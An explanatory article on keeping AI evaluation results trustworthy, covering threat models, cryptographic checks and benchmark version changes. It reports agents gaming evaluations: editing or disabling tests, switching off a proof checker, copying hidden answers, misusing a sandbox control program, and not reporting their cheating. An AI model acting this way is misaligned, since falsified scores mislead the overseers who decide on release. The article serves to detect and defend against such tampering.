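# Integrity of AI evaluations: tying the task specification to the recorded result

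## What must stay unchanged between the task and the score?

In an AI evaluation, an evaluator gives an AI system a set of tasks, collects its output and computes a score. Other people rely on that score when they decide whether to release a model, buy access to it or restrict it. Producing the score involves many files and programs. If one of them changes during the evaluation, the score can change even though the system's ability has not.

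Suppose an evaluator gives a system 500 tasks, such as repairing faults in existing software, and marks each one pass or fail. The system passes 410, for a score of 82.0%. The evaluator had set the pass mark at 85%, or 425 tasks, so 15 small changes that each turned a fail into a pass would reverse the verdict.

### From the specification to the published figure

Descriptions of the evaluation process differ mainly in how many stages they divide it into. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has three: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) has four. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) has six, including a separate stage for when an agent's work passes to the scorer. A more detailed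 division is useful here because a change can occur wherever one file or program takes over from another.

An evaluation begins as a task specification, which includes everything that determines what the evaluator asks and how the evaluator judges the answer. It covers the prompts, dataset version, environment, tools, limits on time or length, scoring rule and pass mark. These are often kept in several places, but *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark of long professional tasks, defines each task in a single program with three functions. One declares the task and the computing resources it needs, one puts a virtual machine into a fixed starting state, and one scores the output between 0 and 1. The agent receives only the task description and some metadata. This design keeps the specification in one place, but it also lets anyone who can edit that file change the task and its scoring together.

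During set-up, the harness turns the specification into something that runs. The harness is the software that presents tasks, calls the scorer and saves the results. It starts an environment and connects the system under test, which is the model together with the software and settings through which it acts. This step produces a prepared machine and a record of its configuration. Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), keeps such a record in each log. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, the record includes the task version, the dataset and its sample IDs, the model, the package versions and the commit (the identifier of a saved version) of the evaluation code. A flag called "dirty" marks runs whose code had uncommitted changes. When that flag is on, the commit in the log doesn't exactly match the code that ran, and the uncommitted changes may exist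 only on one person's laptop.

The run then produces a transcript, also called a trajectory, which contains the messages, the tool calls and their results. Settings can change during the run. Inspect lets an operator change limits during an evaluation, and its log records who made each change, when and why. A reader who checks only the launch settings could therefore have the wrong ones.

The system's early outputs are everything it produces before the scorer starts. In the example, these are 500 repairs plus whatever else the system left in its workspaces, such as logs, intermediate results and perhaps a closing message that all tests pass. Only some of this should reach the scorer, so at the handover the harness picks out the files that the scorer will read, and those files form the submission. Zheng and colleagues want the evaluator to declare these files in advance, so that nothing else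 the agent has written is passed on.

The scorer is the code, model or person that turns outputs into a score. Here it produces 500 separate verdicts, usually with a message explaining each. Aggregation reduces them to one figure, which depends partly on the evaluator's choices. Suppose that 20 of the 90 failures were crashes and the evaluator left crashed tasks out of the count. The score would rise from 82% (410 out of 500) to 85.4% (410 out of 480), which is enough to pass. Publication, the last step, turns the figure into a line in a report or on a leaderboard, which is all most people see.

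### What a reader of "82%" takes on trust

The reader assumes that the system attempted the 500 tasks in the version the report names, under the stated limits, and that the pass mark was set at 85% before anyone saw the result. The reader also assumes that the scorer marked every output from this run, and that nobody edited the outputs or chose the best of several attempts. Finally, the scorer should be the one in the specification, and it should actually have returned 410 passes.

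A model name does not fully identify the system under test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one of them stores the model's weights at lower precision. NAAIMES asks evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the code commit, the prompt templates and the inference and scoring settings, and to keep the full logs of the model under test and of any model that acts as judge.

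Recorded scores do not always hold up when rechecked. Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026), in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, examined 84 recorded passes from Agents' Last Exam. They checked whether the benchmark's own grader gave the same verdict when rerun on the saved output, whether the answer came from traceable computation, whether the agent's claim of success matched the outcome, and whether five repeat runs fell in the same score band. Only 19 of the 84 met all four conditions. This count is strict, because it also excludes passes whose grader could not run offline or where the agent succeeded only some of the time. But some of the recorded passes scored zero on regrading, so their saved output does not match their recorded score, whatever the cause.

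### Integrity and validity

These checks mix questions about integrity and validity, and an evaluation can lack either one without lacking the other. Integrity means that the recorded task, outputs and score are the ones actually in use during the evaluation, and that nobody altered them without authority. Validity means that a score measures the ability or behaviour that people take it to measure.

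In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched CAISI's past transcripts for cheating and found a clear example on an internal benchmark. Some tasks required an agent to break into a server through a particular known flaw. Agents instead flooded the server with requests until it crashed, and the scorer gave them credit. At least 4.8% of that benchmark's logs showed a success that came from cheating. Such a record can accurately show the task the evaluator set, the commands the agent ran, and a score that followed the scorer's rule. The score is still invalid because it doesn't measure skill at exploiting the flaw.

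In the opposite case, the scorer wrongly rejects correct repairs on six of the 500 tasks. An engineer notices after the run, corrects the scorer, runs it again and tells nobody. The new score may well be the better measurement, but the scorer in the published specification did not produce it. A second evaluator who follows the specification will therefore get a different number and have no way to learn why. Integrity has failed, even though validity may have improved. The same correction made openly would be fine, which is why the definition of integrity rules out only unauthorized changes.

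Many real cases damage both at once. Hamin and Edelman also found agents that commented out the assertions in a coding benchmark's tests, the lines that check whether the program behaves correctly. This alters the scoring files and makes the score meaningless.

The distinction determines which remedy can work. A perfect record of the server-crashing run would still preserve a misleading number. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that even ordinary searching, caching or file access that complies with every rule can invalidate the measurement if it lets the agent succeed without the ability being tested. Checking for alterations will not detect this problem. NIST, the US standards institute that houses CAISI, likewise judges cheating by whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood or meant.

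### Preventing a change and detecting one

An evaluator can protect a file by preventing changes to it or by detecting them afterwards. Running the scorer on a machine that the agent cannot reach prevents the agent from changing the scorer's files. Comparing those files with a reference copy after the run detects changes, whether they came from the agent, a colleague or a failing disk.

Some tools combine prevention and detection. The checker that Zheng and colleagues built monitors a run live and can block a forbidden step before it affects the score. It can also replay the stored evidence later. If it does not recognise an event that bears on the score, it returns "Inconclusive" instead of passing the run. HackDetect, from Shao and colleagues, only detects. It uses four retained records (the benchmark specification, the trajectory, the submitted artifact and the score record) and neither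 monitors the run nor rescores it.

Outsiders cannot see preventive measures. If the evaluator states that the scorer ran on a separate machine, a reader who sees a score of 82% has only that statement to rely on. Detection gives the reader something to check, but only if the evidence was kept and someone examines it. By then, a release decision may already depend on the score.

Detecting a change also requires something to compare against that the person who made the change could not alter. UK AISI's *Log Files* describes an Inspect function for correcting scores that preserves the original value, the author of the edit and the reason for it. The same page shows how to load a log, edit it freely and write it back to the same location. Because the edit history is stored in the log file, anyone who can rewrite the file can also rewrite the history. The function is a sensible way for colleagues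 who trust each other to document corrections, but it offers little protection against dishonest edits.

### What hashes, signatures and commitments guarantee

Three tools from cryptography supply that outside point of comparison.

A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of data. The hash function SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any size into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, although researchers have done so for older functions such as MD5 and SHA-1. If the evaluator hashes the scorer before and after the run and gets the same value, the file is identical at both checks. The match does not show who wrote the file, whether the scorer is any good, or whether this file is the one that ran. A hash also does not prevent changes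 to the file, and the check will not detect a change if someone replaces both the file and the stored hash.

A digital signature adds a person or an organisation. The signer holds a private key and uses it to compute a value from the file, and anyone with the matching public key can check that value. A valid signature on the results file shows that someone in possession of the private key signed exactly these bytes. It is no evidence that the contents are true. An evaluator can sign a false score as easily as a correct one, or sign two different versions and show each to a different audience, and a thief with the key can sign anything. Nor does a signature fix a date, since the signer can type whatever date they like into the file. (When the signer is a piece of hardware vouching for the software loaded on it, the signed statement goes by the name of attestation.)

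A commitment is a published value that fixes a piece of data before its owner reveals it. It lets an evaluator keep the test questions secret until after the run and then prove that they did not change. The evaluator usually adds a long random string to the data, hashes the two together and publishes the hash. Later, the evaluator releases both the data and the string so that anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches.

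The random string is needed to keep the total secret. An evaluation with 500 pass-or-fail tasks has only 501 possible totals, so if the evaluator published a plain hash of the number of passes, a reader could hash every number from 0 to 500 and see which one matched. Hashing the total together with the random string prevents this, and the evaluator still cannot produce a different total that matches the published value.

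An evaluator may publish a commitment and never open it. The evaluator may also publish one commitment to a pass mark of 85% and another to 80%, then open whichever suits the result. And a commitment shows that the pass mark was set before the run only if others can trust its publication date.

All three tools work on bytes, so they are relevant to integrity. CAISI could not have used them to distinguish crashing a server from exploiting its flaw. Larger constructions, such as hash chains and Merkle trees, apply the same fingerprints to whole logs and collections of files.

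### Why agents raise the stakes

In a question-answering evaluation, the model writes only its reply. The harness holds the questions, the answer key and the scorer. The model may have memorised the answers, or its reply may sway another model that grades it, but it cannot edit the key unless the software has a fault.

An agent works inside the environment, where it writes files, runs programs and often has internet access. The files that the evaluator wants to keep fixed may be in the same directory as the agent's work. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models tried, often successfully, to raise their scores by modifying tests or scoring code, or by getting hold of an existing implementation. Machine-learning engineering is especially exposed to such tampering because, as *RewardHackingAgents* (2026) points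 out, the judge is often an evaluation script in the workspace that the agent can modify.

Running the scorer on a separate machine helps, but it was not enough in one run that Zheng and colleagues describe. The task was to prove a theorem in Lean, a language whose core program, the kernel, checks each proof. The agent submitted a "proof" that the kernel would have rejected, along with a setting that switched off the kernel check. The isolated scorer applied the submission as instructed, rebuilt the project from scratch and awarded full marks. The agent had changed what the scorer's check meant through the submission itself, the one route that the evaluator had left open on purpose.

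In another of their cases, the submission itself was harmless. The task was to work out which records in a telecoms dataset belonged to the same customer. One agent wrote a program that inferred this from the data. Another found the benchmark's public repository, downloaded the hidden answers and converted them into the required format. Both received full marks. A reader with only the final files cannot tell copied answers from inferred ones, so for agents the transcript and network records must stay unaltered too, along with the task, the submission and the scorer.

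It is hard to say how often agents do this. Human reviewers working with Zheng and colleagues found reward hacking, which means gaining score by a route other than the intended task, in 314 of 456 runs (69%). Those runs came from a pool of more than 31,000 and included deliberately elicited exploits, so 69% is not an estimate of the ordinary rate. Hamin and Edelman found successful cheating in 0.1% to 4.8% of logs, depending on the benchmark and the type of cheating, and they present those figures as lower bounds. In the running example, 3% of the tasks is 15 passes, which is the whole gap between 82% and the pass mark.

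## Who could alter an evaluation, and at which point?

A threat model describes who might change an evaluation, why, and what they can reach. The choice of threat model determines the trusted computing base, the components that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. For example, the servers can be part of that base if the evaluator is worried only about the agent, but not if the evaluator rents them from a company with a stake in the result.

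A change to an evaluation may come from the system under test, its developer, the evaluator's staff, the operator of the machines, a supplier of data or software, or an accident. One organisation can fill several of these roles. A developer that tests its own model on its own servers is also the evaluator and the operator of the machines.

### The system under test

An agent can tamper with its evaluation without intending to deceive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* that agents tend to take the easiest path to a high score, whether or not it solves the task. In the threat model of *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the agent comes across a weak point, such as a parser, a metadata file or a benchmark script, while exploring its workspace as a normal part of the task. Its instructions do not mention evaluation or monitoring.

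The set-up determines what an agent can reach. *RewardHackingAgents* covers what an agent can do to the files in its workspace but leaves out attacks on the operating system. An agent with internet access can reach much more. In one cyber evaluation, UK AISI had enabled internet access and disabled the developers' misuse filters. It discovered an incident when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a testing system through Tor, an anonymity network.

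When the adversary is the agent being evaluated, the evaluator has to trust the machine, the harness and the scorer, but not the agent's account of its own work. Every model that UK AISI tested for cheating attempted it. The models did not reliably report it when asked, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it either.

### Six stages and seven conditions

Zheng and colleagues designed BenchShield for this adversary, the agent together with any untrusted code it runs. BenchShield's six stages are set-up, the agent phase, handoff of the declared files to the scorer, outcome computation by the scorer, reward collection and release. In reward collection, the harness reads the scorer's result and records it as the score. At release, logs, feedback or saved state become available to the agent or to later runs.

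Seven conditions, numbered I1 to I7, should hold along the way. Here is each one, with a way it could fail in the example of the 500 software repairs:

- I1, observation integrity: protected material stays hidden from the agent. It fails if the agent reads the hidden tests before writing a repair.
- I2, authority integrity: the agent controls nothing that belongs to the scorer. It fails if the agent edits the script that runs the tests.
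- I3, handoff integrity: only declared files reach the scorer. It fails if an undeclared configuration file travels with the repair and the test program loads it.
- I4, reward provenance: the recorded score comes from the scorer's own output. It fails if the harness reads the score from a file that the agent wrote.
- I5, failure handling: crashes, timeouts and malformed outputs never count as passes. It fails if the tests time out and the harness records a pass.
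- I6, release and reset integrity: nothing protected leaks out of a run or carries over into the next. It fails if a log from the first attempt shows the expected answers and the second attempt can read it.
- I7, semantic adequacy: an accepted result means what the benchmark intends. It fails if a "repair" recognises the test inputs and returns the right answers for those alone.

A single exploit can break several conditions in turn. In the runs that Zheng and colleagues studied, the most common sequence was I2 followed by I4. The agent gained control of something the scorer relied on, and the score then came from a source the agent could influence.

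The first six conditions are structural, meaning that each depends on who could see, change or pass on a particular object at a particular stage. The infrastructure can log those events, so once the evaluator has declared which files belong to the scorer, a program can check the log. If the agent wrote to one of those files, I2 failed, regardless of the content. Zheng and colleagues also expressed the six conditions as rules in TLA+, a language for specifying systems, and used a model checker to test whether a safe configuration can ever reach a forbidden state and whether an honest run can still succeed. Even if the rules pass both tests, a real server may still fail to enforce them.

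Rule I7 concerns what a result means, which a reviewer cannot determine from a log of file access. In one case, the task was to write a program that grades mathematics answers, run a particular small model on a set of problems and report its accuracy. The agent hard-coded the visible test cases into its grader, which handled other cases by looking up the expected verdict in the memory of the program that called it. The agent then filled the results file from the answer key without running the model. Because the task required exactly these files, the agent's recorded actions broke none of the first six rules. A reviewer could see the problem only by comparing the contents of the files with the purpose of the task.

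BenchShield uses AI auditors to judge questions such as whether downloading a public solution was research or cheating. Their labels can flag a run but cannot change the logged events. The labels are judgements, and two competent reviewers may disagree about them.

The division between the first six conditions and I7 does not exactly match the one between integrity and validity. An agent that reads the answer key alters nothing, and the record of its run may be completely accurate. I1 still forbids this because the infrastructure can detect the access without anyone judging what the answer means.

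### The developer

A good result lets a developer release a model sooner, sell it to more customers or satisfy a regulator. On a test for dangerous abilities, a good result is a low score. Even when somebody else runs the test, the developer often provides access to the model through an interface and controls everything behind it. The developer can then return answers that ordinary users would never get, or connect the interface to a different model.

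*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case from outside AI evaluation, which Reuters reported in 2025. Japanese regulators were looking for scam ads in the Meta Ad Library, a tool for searching advertisements. According to Reuters, Meta monitored the keywords and celebrity names they searched for, repeatedly ran the same searches itself and deleted the ads that came up. The regulators could have kept a perfect record of their searches and still got a false picture, because Meta had changed what those searches would find.

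A developer may need to falsify very few answers to pass an audit. Suppose a model approves or rejects loan applications, and it fails the audit if its approval rates for two groups differ by more than a set tolerance. The auditor sends 400 applications, 200 from each group. Changing one answer moves one group's rate by 1/200, or 0.005. If the model's true gap exceeds the tolerance by 0.01, the developer can pass by changing two of the 400 answers. Godinot and colleagues prove that the number of changes needed is at least the excess gap multiplied by the size of the smaller group, so an unbalanced test set makes the deception easier.

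The auditor could plant k queries whose true answers it already knows, for instance because it put them to the public version of the model earlier. If the developer changes m of n answers and fails to recognise a planted query with probability q, the chance of catching at least one change is 1 − (1 − qm/n)^k. With two changes in 400 answers and 20 planted queries that the developer never recognises, the chance is only about 9.5%.

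Godinot and colleagues propose making the developer answer a much larger set of queries without learning which ones the auditor will use. The auditor retrieves those answers through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for fetching database entries without revealing which ones were fetched. A dishonest developer then has to change many more answers to be confident of passing, which makes the changes easier to catch.

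All of this can happen even if the auditor's harness and scorer work perfectly, because the answers they process may be false. A system can also change during a test without any dishonesty by the developer. Godinot and colleagues mention a 2020 study of polarization on Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice.

### The evaluator and its staff

Someone on the evaluator's staff may want to meet a deadline, keep a client or support a conclusion the organisation has already announced. The motive to keep a client is strongest where the company under audit pays the auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) has an appendix on the risks of this arrangement.

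The evaluator controls the specification, the harness, the scorer and the log, and so can alter almost anything. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists the ways to tamper with a related kind of evaluation, in which a public agency uses a language model to help score grant proposals. An insider could change a score after the model produces it but before the agency records it. The agency could run a different model or scoring rubric from the one it declared. Someone could also remove damaging passages from a proposal before the model reads it. Applicants can hide instructions to the scoring model in their documents, for example in white text on a white page, which puts them in much the same position as a system under test that is judged by a model.

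If an insider takes the first route and changes the score before anyone records it, the false score receives a valid hash and a place in the log. Every later check will then show only that the score has not changed since it was recorded. Bicakci therefore has the scoring environment sign each result before the result leaves that environment, so that an independent auditor or appeals board can check it.

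To guard against tampering by the evaluator, a reader needs a commitment stored by someone else, a copy of the log from the time of the run, or a signature made with a key that the evaluator's staff cannot use.

### The operator of the machines

The host is whoever controls the physical machines and the software that manages them, often a cloud company. Its staff, or an intruder with the same access, might want to steal the model's weights or the secret test questions. A host with an interest in the score might also want to change it. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) assumes a host that can copy the machine's memory, return a virtual machine to an earlier state and infer secrets from side effects of the computation. Such a host could rewind a run and repeat it until it got the score it wanted. The paper also assumes an attacker on the network who can intercept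 and alter messages.

BenchShield does not protect against an operator who controls the evaluation host. Its trusted computing base includes the host, the operating system and the software that runs the agent's container, along with BenchShield's own validator, recorder and checker. Such an operator could falsify the events the checker relies on, and the run would still look clean.

The design by Schnabl and colleagues starts from different assumptions about who distrusts whom. The developer will not give the auditor the model's weights, and the auditor will not show the developer the test questions, since that would make cheating easy. Neither trusts the third party that owns the machines. Both therefore send encrypted material into a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated environment designed to stop the machines' operator from reading or changing its memory. The trusted computing base then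 includes the hardware vendor, the enclave's firmware and a published software image, but not the host.

The prototype by Schnabl and colleagues uses Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, so everyone still has to trust a vendor, in this case the cloud provider itself. A party that suspects Amazon gains little. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on several vendors' hardware, which would let each party choose whose attestation to believe, but one broken enclave would then be enough to leak the weights or the questions.

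The enclave also gives little protection against the agent being evaluated. A sandbox inside it keeps malicious code in the model or the audit from interfering with the enclave's own logic, but the attestation only ties a result to a particular model, dataset and audit program. If the agent caused the audit program to compute a wrong score, the attestation of that score would still be authentic.

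### Suppliers and accidents

Evaluators rarely write everything they use. They download datasets and software packages, and they may rent the sandbox in which the agent works. A malicious supplier could favour one model or plant a backdoor, and any supplier can do damage by mistake. Godinot and colleagues note that errors in data that companies shared with researchers have undermined published work. If a file is already faulty when it arrives, the evaluator's hashes will still match before and after the run, because both are hashes of the faulty version.

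Zheng and colleagues found one flaw in a sandbox provider's control program, which builds and manages the containers. The task was to plan city districts in the game Civilization VI. The agent had no permission to write to the directory that the scorer would read, but it discovered that the control program accepted requests from inside the container without a password. It used the program to place an answer file in that directory with administrator rights. The scorer rejected the file, so the score stayed at zero. Every benchmark that runs on the same sandbox configuration inherits the flaw, and developers could not find it by reading their own tasks because the control program is not in the benchmark's files.

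Accidental errors can affect any component of an evaluation. *Benchmarks as Software* describes an audit that found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. After the auditors fixed the defects, scores across 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points, although the ranking hardly changed. In the running example, a rise of only 3 points would take the system from 82% to the pass mark.

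Discrepancies also arise without tampering. *RewardHackingAgents* includes control runs in which the agent made no edits. The reported metric still disagreed with the trusted reference in 7 of 120 runs with one model and 4 of 120 with another. The benchmark labels these runs inconclusive because a mismatch alone is poor evidence of tampering.

An evaluator guarding only against accidents can trust people's intentions and need only check their work. Even a hash stored in the same folder as the results helps, because a disk failure that corrupts the results will not also change the hash to match. Stronger safeguards catch mistakes too. Schnabl and colleagues point out that their enclave would expose mixed-up audit results or the deployment of the wrong model version.

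### Why one safeguard is not enough

Suppose a developer runs an evaluation on its own servers and streams every command the agent issues to a log outside the agent's environment. The agent cannot erase those entries, so the log is useful evidence of what the agent did. But the developer can delete a line, discard a failed run or write a new log from scratch, so a regulator who distrusts the developer has no more reason to trust the log than the developer's word.

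Public leaderboards have to deal with both models that exploit loopholes and submitters who cheat. Under Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update*, a trial in which the model exploited a loophole scores zero, while cheating leads the maintainers to take down the whole submission and decide whether the organisation may resubmit. Wang and colleagues similarly call it reward hacking when a default agent finds the exploit during an ordinary run, and cheating when somebody has prepared the agent with tricks beforehand. Terminal-Bench now also requires a trajectory for every passing trial. This should expose many agents that fetched a solution from the internet, but it is weaker against a dishonest submitter, who could alter the trajectory before sending it in.

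A safeguard may block only one of the routes open to a single adversary. *RewardHackingAgents* ran scripted attacks on three machine-learning tasks. Scoring with a clean copy of the evaluation code stopped every attempt to falsify the metric, but none of the attempts to train on the test data. Blocking access to the test data stopped all of the training attempts, but none of the attempts to falsify the metric. Stopping both kinds of attack required both safeguards.

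The table below sets out what each source might change and what evidence would reveal it:

| Source of the change | What changes | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| System under test | Scoring files, or undeclared files in the submission | Comparison with a clean copy of the scorer; a list of files at the handoff, made outside the agent's environment |
| System under test | No file, but the agent obtains the answers | File-access and network records from outside the agent's environment |
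| Developer | The model behind the interface, or its answers to test queries | Answers to the same queries obtained as an ordinary user; an attestation of which model ran |
| Evaluator or insider | Scores, logs or the pass mark | A commitment that others stored before the run; a signature made where the scorer ran; regrading by somebody else |
| Host | Memory, machine state or saved files | A hardware attestation tied to this particular run; hashes stored elsewhere |
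| Supplier | Dataset, package or sandbox | Comparison with an independently obtained copy; records of what the software did during the run |
| Accident | Any of these | Ordinary hash comparison; regrading; repeat runs |

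## What happens when the task specification changes?

A benchmark's maintainers can change its tasks, reference answers or scoring rules without changing its name, so two scores reported under that name may come from different tests.

A task specification can have many parts, as in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives the full prompt and the limits. A model may use up to 1,000,000 tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes), and once it reaches 660,000 it must submit an answer in its next message. It can run Python programs for up to 30 seconds each, with eight additional libraries in fixed versions. A correct answer earns one point, and a wrong or missing answer earns none.

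A change to the task specification could change a model's score. A higher token limit gives the model more room to check its work. A new library version in the environment image, the saved copy of the machine on which each task starts, can make a working program crash. The problems, reference answers, prompt template, available tools and scorer's code can also change. Changing the pass mark alters the verdict but not the score, and is most suspicious when someone picks the new mark after seeing the result.

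### Dropping tasks

Excluding 20 failed tasks, such as the crashed tasks in the running example, raises the score from 82.0% (410/500) to 85.4% (410/480), above the 85% pass mark. Excluding 18 would be enough, since 410/482 is just over 85%. The system's answers and the verdicts on the remaining tasks do not change.

Dropping 20 tasks at random would remove about 16 passes and 4 failures and leave the score near 82%, so the gain comes from choosing which tasks to drop based on their results.

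An evaluator can inflate a score by removing faulty tasks without any dishonest intent, because people check the test after a surprising failure but usually not after a pass. Suppose a model passes 410 of 500 tasks, or 82.0%, and 50 of the tasks are faulty, 41 among the passes and nine among the failures. An evaluator who reviews only the failures removes nine tasks and reports 410/491, or 83.5%. One who reviews everything removes all 50 and reports 369/450, or 82.0%. The record should therefore list the dropped tasks and the reason for each, and state whether anyone checked the passed tasks by the same rule.

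### A change to the tasks: FrontierMath

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch promised new scores once people had checked the flagged problems. On 12 June it released version 2, which corrected 135 problems and removed 12, so the update affected 147 of the original 350 (42%). Version 1 remains available.

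Epoch also scored some notable older models on the new version. Their scores rose but the rankings stayed broadly similar, according to *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch's posts by the news aggregator backlist.

Without those new scores, the effect of correcting problems could be mistaken for an improvement in the models. If one model scored 40% on version 1 and its successor scored 50% on version 2, part of the ten-point gain might come from the corrections, and finding out how much would require scoring the older model on version 2. A FrontierMath record therefore needs the version number. It also needs to state which problems count toward the score, because Epoch normally excludes the 12 public ones.

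### A change to the analysis: METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon is an estimate of how long a task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, where the length of a task is the time that a skilled person needs for it. METR runs each model several times on about 230 tasks and fits a curve to the passes and failures:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the length of the task and p is the predicted chance of success. The fitting program estimates h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. It has a large effect on the 80% horizon, which equals h × (1/4)^(1/β). For a model with h = 12 hours, a slope of 0.6 gives an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 11 minutes, and a slope of 0.8 gives about 2 hours 7 minutes.

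Until 3 March 2026, the program also penalised large values of β, which made every curve somewhat too flat. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), this mistake tended to raise the 50% horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones. The fix cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. METR could apply it to the existing results because the tasks, runs and pass-or-fail verdicts had not changed.

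METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new measurements, lists the correction in its dated updates and links to the data and analysis code. However, the label "Time Horizon 1.1" identifies the task suite and general method, so it covers figures from both before and after the fix. A reader comparing a February figure with an April figure also needs the date or the version of the analysis code.

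A 20% correction is small compared with the uncertainty in these estimates, whose confidence intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions. The choice of tasks can matter more. METR calculated a 50% horizon for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 of 11 hours 59 minutes on the full suite, and 7 hours 11 minutes without the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the suite. Most of the gap came from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR found no sign in its own simple checks that the model had memorised them.

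Improving a model's results can lower its 50% horizon. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on very easy tasks had been flattening the fitted curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. An evaluator who excused those failures as glitches would report a shorter horizon. The effect of a change to the data is therefore hard to guess without refitting the curve.

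### A change to the system's set-up: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the system has to work out by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. The games and the scoring rule were the same for both.

The lower score came from the Standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The higher score came from the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The runs also differed in reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons. At the maximum setting, the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter harness, so the harness accounts for nearly all of the original gap.

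OpenAI had already seen a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, described in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with a summary, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

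ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies through the same minimal interface. OpenAI recommends testing with the settings its customers use. Both approaches are sensible, although OpenAI has an obvious interest in settings that suit its own models. ARC Prize has decided to report both results with labels, but the labels only help if people repeat them. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% from the Provider Adapter with Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness for both, Astra scores 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large gain. To keep such results comparable, a record has to include the harness and its version, what the model can remember between steps, and the reasoning effort.

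### Tests that don't match the task

Some specifications are faulty from the start. SWE-bench, a widely used coding benchmark, takes its tasks from resolved issues in public software projects. The system receives the text of an issue and the code from before the developers fixed it. It never sees the tests, but its fix must pass all of them. Since the developers wrote those tests to check their own fix, a different but correct fix may fail.

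OpenAI tried to remove such tasks in 2024. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported that many faults remained. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

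In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required specific implementation details that were not given in the description. For example, one test file imports a function called get_annotation, so a repair that gives the function any other name fails with an import error. In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description left out. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three.

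The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the full 500, and the 362 unreviewed problems might include more. If no system could solve the 82 honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, below the 85% pass mark in the running example.

Some models may pass faulty tasks because they have memorized the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that was not clearly specified in the description, and the model wrote in its reasoning that the project had added the parameter around a particular release.

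OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, as a replacement, but later retracted the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for review. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). Overly strict tests and incomplete descriptions were again among the causes. Some descriptions also pointed to the wrong behaviour or contradicted the tests, and some tests were so weak that an incomplete fix could pass.

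Strict tests lower scores and weak tests raise them, so adding a fixed number of points can't correct the total. Frontier models' pass rate on the public tasks had reached 80.3%, or about 587 passes. The engineers judged all but 482 of the tasks broken, so even if the model behind that score had passed all 482, at least 105 of its passes must have come from broken tasks. Weak tests could explain some of these passes, and copying could explain others. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' commit histories.

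### Proving a conflict before the run

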